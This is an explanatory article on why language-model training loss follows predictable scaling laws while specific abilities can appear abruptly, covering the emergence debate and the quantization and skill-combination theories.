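# Predictable training loss and unpredictable specific abilities in scaled AI models

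## Training loss and why it can be forecast

A large language model is a program that predicts text, one small piece at a time. Its loss is an average measure of how badly it predicts. Before an expensive training run, developers can forecast roughly what the final loss will be, but they have had far less success forecasting what the finished model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls it paradoxical that loss improves predictably as developers spend more on training, while a particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, may appear abruptly at some model size.

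Predictable training loss encourages investment in very large models. A company that can calculate the resources needed to reach a given loss can weigh their cost against the expected benefit, which makes building such a model less risky. However, the calculation doesn't predict which specific abilities the model will have.

### From a probability to a loss

Language models process text as tokens, which may be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

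Given the text so far, a model uses its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Large models have billions of parameters. Developers set them during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Software runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Later stages, including reinforcement learning (training by reward), are called post-training. The loss forecasts described here concern pretraining.

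The penalty for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss on one token = −ln(p)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss is zero only when the model is certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake is penalized heavily. Cross-entropy loss is the average of these per-token losses over many tokens, measured in nats, after the natural logarithm. The three tokens above have an average loss of 1.80, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.80, or 0.165, for the right token (strictly, the geometric mean). A model that spread its guesses evenly over Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, a web demonstration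 of one small model, colors each token in a visitor's text a deeper red the higher its loss.

Benchmarks measure ability with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and random guessing earns 25 per cent. HumanEval measures how often a model writes a correct short Python program. Loss is the mean penalty per token, while a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks done correctly, and neither is defined in terms of the other.

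### The laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that gives loss as a function of scale: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the amount of computation. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. All three measures of scale gave the same kind of curve, a power law. For computation C it reads

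L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and on how the text divides into tokens. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, in each case provided that the other resources were not in short supply. With logarithmic scales on both axes a power law is a straight line, which makes it easy to extend with a ruler. The slope is shallow. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95.

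The fit needed so few inputs because most other design choices had little effect on the loss. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the depth and width of their networks while holding the parameter count fixed, a network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer one.

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Running a model over one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total computation is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data.

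Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. At the AI laboratory DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor cannot know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Minimising this sum for a fixed amount of computation, they found that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so ten times the computation means about three times as much of each. They attributed the earlier result partly to Kaplan's team using one fixed training schedule for every run, which made short runs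 look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Many of the team's models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation. This is good evidence for the direction of their correction but weaker evidence for the exact curve because, as they acknowledged, they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scale. Their third fitting method also gave suspiciously narrow intervals, such as 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, reconstructed part of the data and disputed those intervals.

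A fitted scaling law describes training runs made in one particular way. Nobody has derived it from first principles, and developers trust it because it has held. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classes it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that the reason for the power law is still unclear.

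### A forecast worked through

Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, and splits the computation for each as well as possible between parameters and data. The losses here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Computation (smallest run = 1) | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | measured |
| 10 | 2.80 | measured |
| 100 | 2.50 | measured |
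| 1,000 | 2.28 | forecast |
| 10,000 | 2.11 | forecast |

The first tenfold step lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.30, three quarters as much. In a power law with a floor, every tenfold step shrinks the remaining distance to the floor by the same ratio, so the drops shrink by that ratio too. The next two should be 0.225 and 0.169, which puts the loss at 100 times the largest run the developer has paid for at about 2.11. If the developer carries the drops on for ever, they add up to a floor of 1.60. The whole curve is

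L(C) = 1.60 × C^(−0.125) + 1.60

Real fits use dozens or hundreds of runs and a statistical procedure that discounts outliers, but the logic is the same.

The forecast depends on the formula. A developer who left out the floor and drew a straight line on logarithmic axes through the last two measurements would forecast 1.99. That line has an exponent of about 0.05, as do nearly all published power-law fits without a floor, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). The three small runs are too few to determine which formula will hold further out, but they give weak evidence against the straight line, which gives 3.14 for the smallest run instead of the measured 3.20.

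A hundredfold increase in computation has raised the typical probability a model assigns to the right token from about 8 per cent to about 12 per cent. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in forecasting loss corresponds to a large error in computation. Near a loss of 2.11, a run that came in one per cent below the forecast would match the loss predicted for a run with 40 per cent more computation. Developers use this relationship to judge design changes. If a new design reaches a loss of 2.28 with 500 units of computation where the old one needed 1,000, it is twice as efficient.

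### How real forecasts did

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of predicted and actual loss. GPT-4 was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to use small runs to check whether its training system was behaving as it should. It fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same method with a small fraction of GPT-4's computation. The report's wording is loose, but the usual reading is 1/10,000 or less. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fitted curve, with no partial results from the run, to forecast the final loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

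OpenAI reported that its forecast matched GPT-4's final loss with "high accuracy". A graph shows GPT-4's point on the fitted line, but the text gives no percentage error. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training computation, citing competition and safety, and the graph shows computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot redo the forecast.

In 2026 Marin, a project that develops its models in the open, provided a case that is easier to check. It trained its Delphi models with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast in advance and came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less computation than that training run. On the invented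 curve above, a 0.2 per cent error in loss corresponds to a difference of about 7 per cent in computation. Marin has released the checkpoints and the data behind its plots, so others can repeat the fit.

The method also works on data other than text. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small models trained on particle-collision data, then trained five more models at larger budgets. The law's predictions were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at worst.

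In all of these successes, the small runs and the large run followed one carefully matched recipe. Estimates transfer poorly when the recipes differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, who found published scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. The published successes are probably also a selective sample, since laboratories have little reason to publicize forecasts that missed.

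Developers vary in how much they publish about pretraining. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) includes the full training-loss curve of a model with 155 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token, over 10 trillion tokens. The curve has no spikes. The team had used small runs to extrapolate the best learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) rather than the loss, and it took the smooth curve as a sign that it had chosen well. Marin's retrospective on a model with 32 billion parameters described more loss spikes than in its smaller runs, as well as the mixed and sometimes gloomy advice that onlookers gave during training. Microsoft AI (2026) described the pretraining of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as a simple scaling approach with step-by-step improvements to architecture and data. Its announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, gave pretraining metrics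 for the base model separately from the results after post-training, which helps readers tell which stage produced which scores.

### What the forecast covers

Loss is easier to forecast than most things about a model partly because it averages over so many tokens. OpenAI chose it because it was less noisy than other measures across different amounts of computation. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) points out that scaling laws in their standard form apply only to the mixture of text on which researchers fitted them. Loss on other kinds of text can still follow a similar path. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and general web pages, the losses tracked the loss on the training mixture at a roughly constant distance, though these are also broad averages over ordinary prose.

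A model with a lower average loss can still do worse on particular tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of many sorts of text, and scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best model in the world to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's results came out. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of MMLU's 57 subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern more generally. As models grow and their loss falls along a smooth curve, scores on some tasks climb steadily, others level off, and some fall.

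## The abrupt abilities reported by 2022 and the three claims made about them

By 2022, researchers had found several tasks on which small and medium-sized language models scored near zero and the largest model did well. They claimed that the scores jump, that nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models, and that the larger models have something new. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, but writers often treat them as one.

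### The curves that started the debate

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, a family of eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers tested them with few-shot prompting, in which a model reads some solved examples and then tries to solve a new problem without further training. For three-digit addition, they gave each model 50 solved examples, tested it on 2,000 random problems, and counted only exactly correct answers. They also tested the models on word puzzles, such as recovering "inevitably" from "lyinevitab".

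| Parameters | Three-digit addition (% correct) | Word puzzle (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 4.63 |
| 350 million | 0.45 | 9.27 |
| 760 million | 0.30 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 8.40 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 37.9 |

Ganguli and colleagues used the addition scores as their first example of an abrupt ability. Accuracy was below 1 per cent for every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, about 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 problems and found only 17. The wrong answers often contained slips such as a forgotten carry, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

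But OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a gap of almost four doublings. The published scores are consistent with either a steady climb of about 19 points per doubling across that gap or a sudden jump at one particular size.

The second example has an even wider gap between model sizes. On MMLU, the Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30 per cent, little better than guessing, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. The next-largest Gopher model had 7.1 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as the full model.

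The third example concerns Google models that write short computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved their problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Google's own paper on the results, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), described them less dramatically, reporting that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. It called the share of problems solved by at least one of a model's attempts "quite predictable", and the share of all attempts that succeeded less so. Ganguli and colleagues used the share of successful attempts. The two measures can differ widely. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has a 2 per cent success rate on it, but an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

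Ganguli and colleagues used these examples as evidence that specific abilities are unpredictable even though loss is predictable, much as tomorrow's weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages. They also argued that an ability can be surprising without any jump, because a language model accepts any text as input and an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. They illustrated this by having models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They worried that a harmful ability, like the ability to add numbers, might be absent from every small model that a developer tests and present in the large one that the developer releases.

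### Measuring abruptness with BIG-bench

Three curves chosen because they looked abrupt can't show how common abrupt curves are. BIG-bench, which 450 authors at 132 institutions assembled, offered a broader sample of 204 tasks. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those authors, the tasks covered linguistics, mathematics, common sense and science, and the contributors meant them to be too hard for the models of the time. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters and compared them with human raters. Scores generally improved with scale but stayed low. Tasks that relied on knowledge or memorization tended to improve gradually, while breakthroughs were more typical of tasks with several steps or brittle scoring rules.

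BIG-bench has two formulas for describing the shape of a curve. In the notation of Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the scores y₁, y₂ and so on run from the smallest model to the largest, and I is the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

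breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

where a step is the change in score from one model to the next. Both formulas divide the total rise by a measure of step size. A single huge step pulls the mean up, so linearity falls. The median ignores that step and reflects a typical one, so when most steps are tiny, breakthroughness becomes very large.

For GPT-3's addition scores, I is 80.25 points and the median step is 0.25 points, which gives a breakthroughness of 321. Linearity is 2.9. The word puzzle has a breakthroughness of 7.2 and a linearity of 6.1. A perfectly even rise over eight models would score 7 on both measures.

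Neither formula uses the distance between model sizes, however, so the scores depend partly on which sizes the researchers chose to train. GPT-3's step from 13 to 175 billion parameters counts the same as the step from 6.7 to 13 billion. If OpenAI had also trained three models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, each nearly twice the size of the one before, and addition scores had risen evenly from 8.4 to 80.4 per cent, the curve would have gained 18 points with each near-doubling. That is still steep, but its breakthroughness would have dropped from 321 to about 15.

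The choice of cut-off also matters. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to a later analysis that called a curve emergent only if its breakthroughness was above 100. They point out that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have a breakthroughness of only 8.5, although most readers would see a jump.

### What Wei and colleagues meant by "emergent"

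Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave these observations their common name, "emergent abilities", in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They expected performance to stay near random guessing up to some critical scale and then rise well above chance. They likened this to a phase transition in physics, such as the freezing of water. Their examples, which Berti and colleagues put at 137, included arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words.

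They also call a technique emergent if it helps large models but not small ones. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues were careful not to tie an ability to a fixed model size, because a threshold found in one family of models may not hold for another. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters for the arithmetic that GPT-3 began to manage at 13 billion. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and changes to the architecture might explain PaLM's results.

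Wei and colleagues traced their use of the word "emergence" to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that knowing the laws that govern particles is not enough to work out how large collections of them behave. New properties appear at each level of complexity, and each level needs its own research. Anderson was comparing the parts of a system with the whole, whereas Wei and colleagues compared small whole models with large ones. His argument also does not require new properties to appear suddenly, since a property can be impossible to derive from the parts and still change gradually as the system grows.

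### Whether the curve jumps

Discontinuity is the claim that the score rises much faster over some narrow range of scale than it did before. Researchers can never prove from a finite number of models that the curve is truly broken, but they can narrow the range in which the rise happens. They can train models at sizes in between, set more test problems, and repeat each run with different seeds (the numbers that fix its random choices), in case one lucky or unlucky run has distorted the curve. The evidence for a jump gets stronger if the rise keeps fitting into a smaller range, and weaker if the models in between have intermediate scores.

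Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, provide intermediate points with less compute. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022) examined them for Meta's OPT models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters. The study used 12 BIG-bench tasks selected for their linear curves and six selected for their breakthroughs. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy climbed steeply once the models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.08. But performance on the same tasks improved smoothly, though noisily, during training. At least some of the apparent jumps between finished models were therefore rapid but continuous climbs measured at too few points.

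This is good evidence against a sharp break on those six tasks, but it covers only multiple-choice questions and one family of models. Xia and colleagues added that the learning curve of a particular task was still difficult to predict. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a different scoring rule can also make a jump look smooth.

### Whether anyone could have foretold it

Unpredictability is a claim about what people could have known from smaller models. Wei and colleagues inferred it from their definition, reasoning that if an ability is absent from every small model, nobody can predict it by extrapolating those models' performance. This is true of extrapolation, because when all the small models score at chance, extending the trend predicts that larger models will too. But it doesn't rule out a forecast based on some other measurement.

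A change can be both sudden and predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. The closest case in language models comes from 2024 experiments by Du and colleagues, as described by Berti and colleagues. Du's team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks at many points during training. On four of the tasks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, then rose abruptly. The loss predicted the score largely regardless of model size.

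A developer who knew such a threshold could combine it with a scaling law. On the invented curve in the previous section, if an ability appeared at a loss of 2.11, the developer would expect it at 10,000 units of computation. The forecast would be rough because the loss curve is so flat. More seriously, the developer can learn the threshold only from a model that has already crossed it, so Du's result could help forecast when the next model will gain a known ability, but not when a new ability will first appear. The pattern was also found after training, and a real test would need a forecast made beforehand.

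Steady improvement can also surprise people. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to recommend items to users, a job that engineers normally give to specialised systems. They were surprised that larger models did this better, with little effort from the researchers and very little relevant training data. They presented this as an example of smooth improvement. The surprise was only theirs, because no one had published a forecast that the result could contradict.

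Forecasting contests do provide such a record. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, participants in a 2021 contest badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, and the following year's predictions were much more accurate. But the participants also had to guess which models companies would train by then. Their error may have come from underestimating how fast companies would increase spending, rather than from an ability that nobody could have foreseen.

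The fairest test of whether specific abilities are unpredictable is to forecast a larger model's performance on a named task before that model exists, using only results from smaller models. Repeated misses by well-informed forecasters would support unpredictability, while repeated successes would count against it, provided that the forecasters hadn't picked the easy tasks afterwards. CSET makes a related objection to the smoother scores for tasks with jumps, which researchers devised only after the jumps had appeared.

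Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how even informed researchers can misinterpret scores that stay flat as models grow. Guessing earns 50 per cent, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4 per cent. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, without that design change, and it scored well above chance.

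### Whether the ability is new in kind

People use "emergence" for two further claims. The weaker one is that nobody designed the ability. CSET points out that this is true of practically everything a neural network learns in pretraining, because programmers write the learning procedure, not the resulting skills. Researchers can test the claim for a particular ability by checking what the developers trained the model to do and searching the training data for the task. If a laboratory had trained its model on addition exercises, the model's ability to add would not be emergent in this sense.

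GPT-3's results on word puzzles show that an ability nobody designed can grow steadily with model size. OpenAI's researchers invented the puzzles as tasks unlikely to occur in the training data. Nobody built a component for handling letters into the model, and because it reads text as tokens, it has to rearrange letters inside units it normally treats as wholes. Without solved examples, the models could rarely do the puzzles. With examples, their score on puzzles such as turning "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably" rose with every increase in model size, and never by more than about ten points at a time. Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence excludes this ability because it improved smoothly and predictably.

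The stronger claim is that the larger model works in a qualitatively different way, which a test score can suggest but can't establish. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes how GPT-3 models of different sizes answered questions about the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave the right answers almost no probability. Larger ones identified the question as being about a president but favoured George Washington both times. Only the largest models distinguished the two questions. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, even though their answers seemed to change in stages, which the researchers described as "phases of learning".

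Berti and colleagues take a stricter standard from a 2025 paper by the complex systems researchers David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. Under this standard, an internal mechanism much simpler than the full set of parameters must explain the ability. Researchers should be able to show that the mechanism appears along with the ability, that altering it changes the model's behaviour, and that it explains the ability without the details of individual parameters. If a small model already had a less reliable form of the same mechanism, the larger model would differ only in degree. Berti and colleagues say most of the 137 abilities have not been tested this way.

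### How the claims run together

Berti and colleagues first separate the claims and then merge them. They say that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. A page later they introduce emergent abilities as ones that appear abruptly, and they treat the abruptness as the reason that nobody can foresee them. They also report a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of thousands of models on 12 benchmarks, which found no sharp transitions. Sun and Wang called what they found "gradual emergent abilities", a phrase that contradicts Wei and colleagues' definition but makes sense if "emergent" means something else. Some of the curves were continuous but bent, so that scores stopped improving or fell at larger sizes. Extending the early part of such a curve in a straight line would have given wrong predictions, even though the curve had no jumps.

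Havlík, a philosopher, argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that networks have abilities that their individual neurons lack, which is close to Anderson's sense of "emergent". But he moves between this argument, the sudden appearance of abilities, and the practical impossibility of predicting when they will appear. His argument about neurons would be just as strong if every ability grew smoothly and predictably.

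CSET reports that the US House Science Committee described Wei and colleagues' paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", referring to a 2023 Stanford paper that attributed the jumps to the choice of score. If the Stanford paper is right, it weakens the claim that the curves are discontinuous. But it doesn't settle whether anyone could have predicted in 2020, from the smaller GPT-3 models alone, that the largest would add three-digit numbers correctly four times out of five.

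## How a smooth average loss can contain abrupt changes

A language model's loss can fall smoothly while its score on one task jumps, because the loss is an average over all the text it is trained on and any single task makes up very little of that text. This follows from arithmetic alone, but two theories from 2023 also attempt to connect the falling average with the abilities a model gains.

### The arithmetic of averaging

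Suppose that every token belongs to exactly one task, such as finishing a sum, closing a bracket or supplying a name. If task k accounts for a share p_k of the tokens, and the model's average loss on those tokens is L_k, then

total loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

A task might make up one token in a million. When the model learns it, the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, so the probability of the right token rises from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. A test of the task would show a large improvement, but the total loss would fall by only 4.9 divided by a million, or about 0.000005.

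No loss forecast is accurate enough to reveal a change this small. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model came within 0.2 per cent, or about 0.004 at a loss of 2.11. That is more than 800 times the effect of learning the task. For the same improvement on its tokens to change the average loss by 0.004, a task would have to make up about one token in 1,200.

If a model learned a thousand of these one-in-a-million tasks at the same moment, the total loss would drop by 0.005 in one small step. If it learned them at different moments, the total loss would slope gently downwards. So a smooth curve can consist entirely of abrupt changes, as long as each is small and they come at different times.

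### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why scaling laws are power laws. Their basic unit is the quantum, an indivisible skill or piece of knowledge, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers.

They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that its loss depends only on which skills it has. They also assume that skills can be ordered from most to least useful for reducing loss, and that a well-trained network learns them in that order. A larger network, or one trained on more data, gets further down the same list. Finally, they assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the share of tokens needing the skill at position k is proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is positive.

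The power law for loss follows in a few lines. Let the loss on tokens that need a given skill be b before the network learns it and c afterwards, with the same two values for every skill. For a network that has learned the first n skills,

L_n = c × (share of tokens needing skills 1 to n) + b × (share needing later skills)

L_n = c + (b − c) × (share needing later skills)

The share needing later skills is proportional to the sum of k^−(a+1) over every k above n. For large n, an integral approximates the sum:

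∫ k^−(a+1) dk, from n to infinity, = n^−a / a

Therefore L_n − c is proportional to n^−a, so the loss approaches its floor c along a power law even though the network learned each skill in a single step.

Two more assumptions connect the number of skills to scale. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters holds a number of skills proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−a. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, D training tokens are enough for a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and this loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

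Michaud and colleagues measured *a* at about 0.083 in real language models. With that value, the one-in-a-million task would be roughly the 33,000th skill on the list. Suppose a network then learned the next 33,000 skills, and each lowered the loss on its own tokens by 4.9. The network would go through 33,000 abrupt changes, but its total loss would fall by about 0.11, in steps averaging 0.000003.

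### The evidence in small models

The first test used an artificial dataset built to satisfy the assumptions. Each input was a string of 100 bits with a label indicating which of 500 subtasks to perform. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was even or odd. Subtask frequencies followed a power law, and a was 0.4. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

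This shows that the mechanism can work, though the exponents matched less well. The theory predicted that the loss would fall as a power of the number of training steps with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because the networks learned many subtasks sooner than predicted. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) provides exact formulas for a simplified version of this problem. With one fitted number, the formulas reproduce simulation results, but each skill improves along an S-shaped curve instead of appearing all at once.

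The evidence from real language models was weaker. The team used Pythia, a public family of models trained on the same text, and recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. Mean loss followed a power law across six models, the smallest with 19 million parameters. The seventh, with 6.4 billion, did not follow the curve, and the team excluded it from the fit. If every token depended on one all-or-nothing skill, the losses should have separated into a learned group and an unlearned group, as in the artificial data, but they did not. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and more so in larger models, but tokens with much higher losses still contributed most of the average.

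Michaud and colleagues also tried to list the skills of the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped the tokens that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many of the 400 groups made sense as skills. One group, for example, contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence.

The theory required group sizes to fall with rank by an exponent of about 1.08. The team measured 1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. But the test was lenient, because exponents within 0.2 of 1.24 allow a to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Across that range, doubling a model's size would remove between 3 and 26 per cent of the loss above the floor. When the team tried the grouping method on artificial data with an exponent they had set to 1.4, it returned about 1.1.

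### Tasks that rest on one skill or on many

Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on single tokens against model size. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they called a token monogenic if it depends on one skill, so that its loss drops when the network learns that skill, and polygenic if it depends on many.

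Suppose eight skills each lower the loss on a token by 0.5, and models acquire them at eight widely spaced sizes. The loss on that token falls from 5 to 1 in small steps, which look like a steady slope on a graph of only a few model sizes. If the eight skills are close together on the list, the loss falls steeply. Michaud and colleagues used this to interpret the BIG-bench measures. They expected high linearity from tasks whose skills are spread widely along the list, and high breakthroughness from tasks that depend on one skill or several neighbouring ones.

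This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, since a sharp curve can be read as one skill and a smooth curve as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth even at the finest level. They also examined only one training run at each model size, so some of the sharp drops could have been noise.

The exponents offer a stricter test of the quantization model, which predicts that loss falls as N^−a with parameters and as D^(−a/(a+1)) with data, so the exponent for data should always be smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and the model would predict 0.25 for data, which is fairly close. Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger exponent for data than for parameters, which contradicts the prediction, but their formula had no floor, so the comparison isn't clean. Michaud and colleagues looked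 at exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to settle the matter.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) raises another problem with the quantization model. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill were exactly proportional to 1/k, as is roughly true of words, the model would give a parameter exponent of zero, which clearly disagrees with observation. The paper's own "Domino" model has the same problem.

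### Arora and Goyal on combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) took the scaling laws as given and worked out what a falling loss implies about a model's skills.

Hoffmann and colleagues' law includes a floor of 1.61, which is the loss that no model can avoid. Raising the training data from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the data term from 0.34 to 0.18. Leaving aside the term for model size, the total loss falls by only about 8 per cent, but the avoidable part nearly halves. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings belong to the avoidable part. In their example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the two groups equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on the question of who feared violence,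 all of it avoidable.

Their proof needs several assumptions:

- Text comes in pieces of a paragraph to a few pages, and understanding each piece takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very large set.
- Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a piece.
- The model's loss on those questions closely tracks its avoidable loss on ordinary text, within a factor of about 1.1.
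- The scaling law holds, and the test text comes from the same source as the training text.

It follows that a model with an avoidable loss of δ makes serious mistakes on at most a fraction 2δ of the pieces. Because each piece uses a random handful of skills, the mistakes can't be concentrated in many skills at once, whichever pieces they fall on, so most skills must work in most of the pieces that need them. This gives a guarantee of the form "at least 80 per cent of skills fail in at most 16 per cent of their pieces".

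The same proof extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of pieces, and a tenfold increase in scale halves that to 5 per cent. If the pieces are joined at random into pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10 per cent of the pairs, which was the smaller model's rate on single pieces. Pairs of skills are scattered across the joined pieces much as single skills were scattered across the original ones, so the proof's guarantee for the smaller model on single skills also holds for the larger model on pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to combinations of four, and a third to combinations of eight.

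Arora and Goyal give the example of a model that does well on single skills, out of a set of 10,000, after 10 billion training tokens. Their theory predicts that at 10 trillion tokens, the model would do well on most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10³² such combinations, so the training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them. Quanta Magazine reported that the theory suggests the largest models are not "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that only repeat what they have read.

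The theory supports that conclusion less strongly than it may seem to. It assumes success on unseen combinations of skills by assuming that the scaling law holds on new text whose skills are mixed at random. The proof translates that success into a statement about skills, but it doesn't explain how a network achieves it. The guarantee also depends on each piece of text using enough skills. When each piece uses only two and the model fails on 10 per cent of pieces, the basic proof guarantees nothing.

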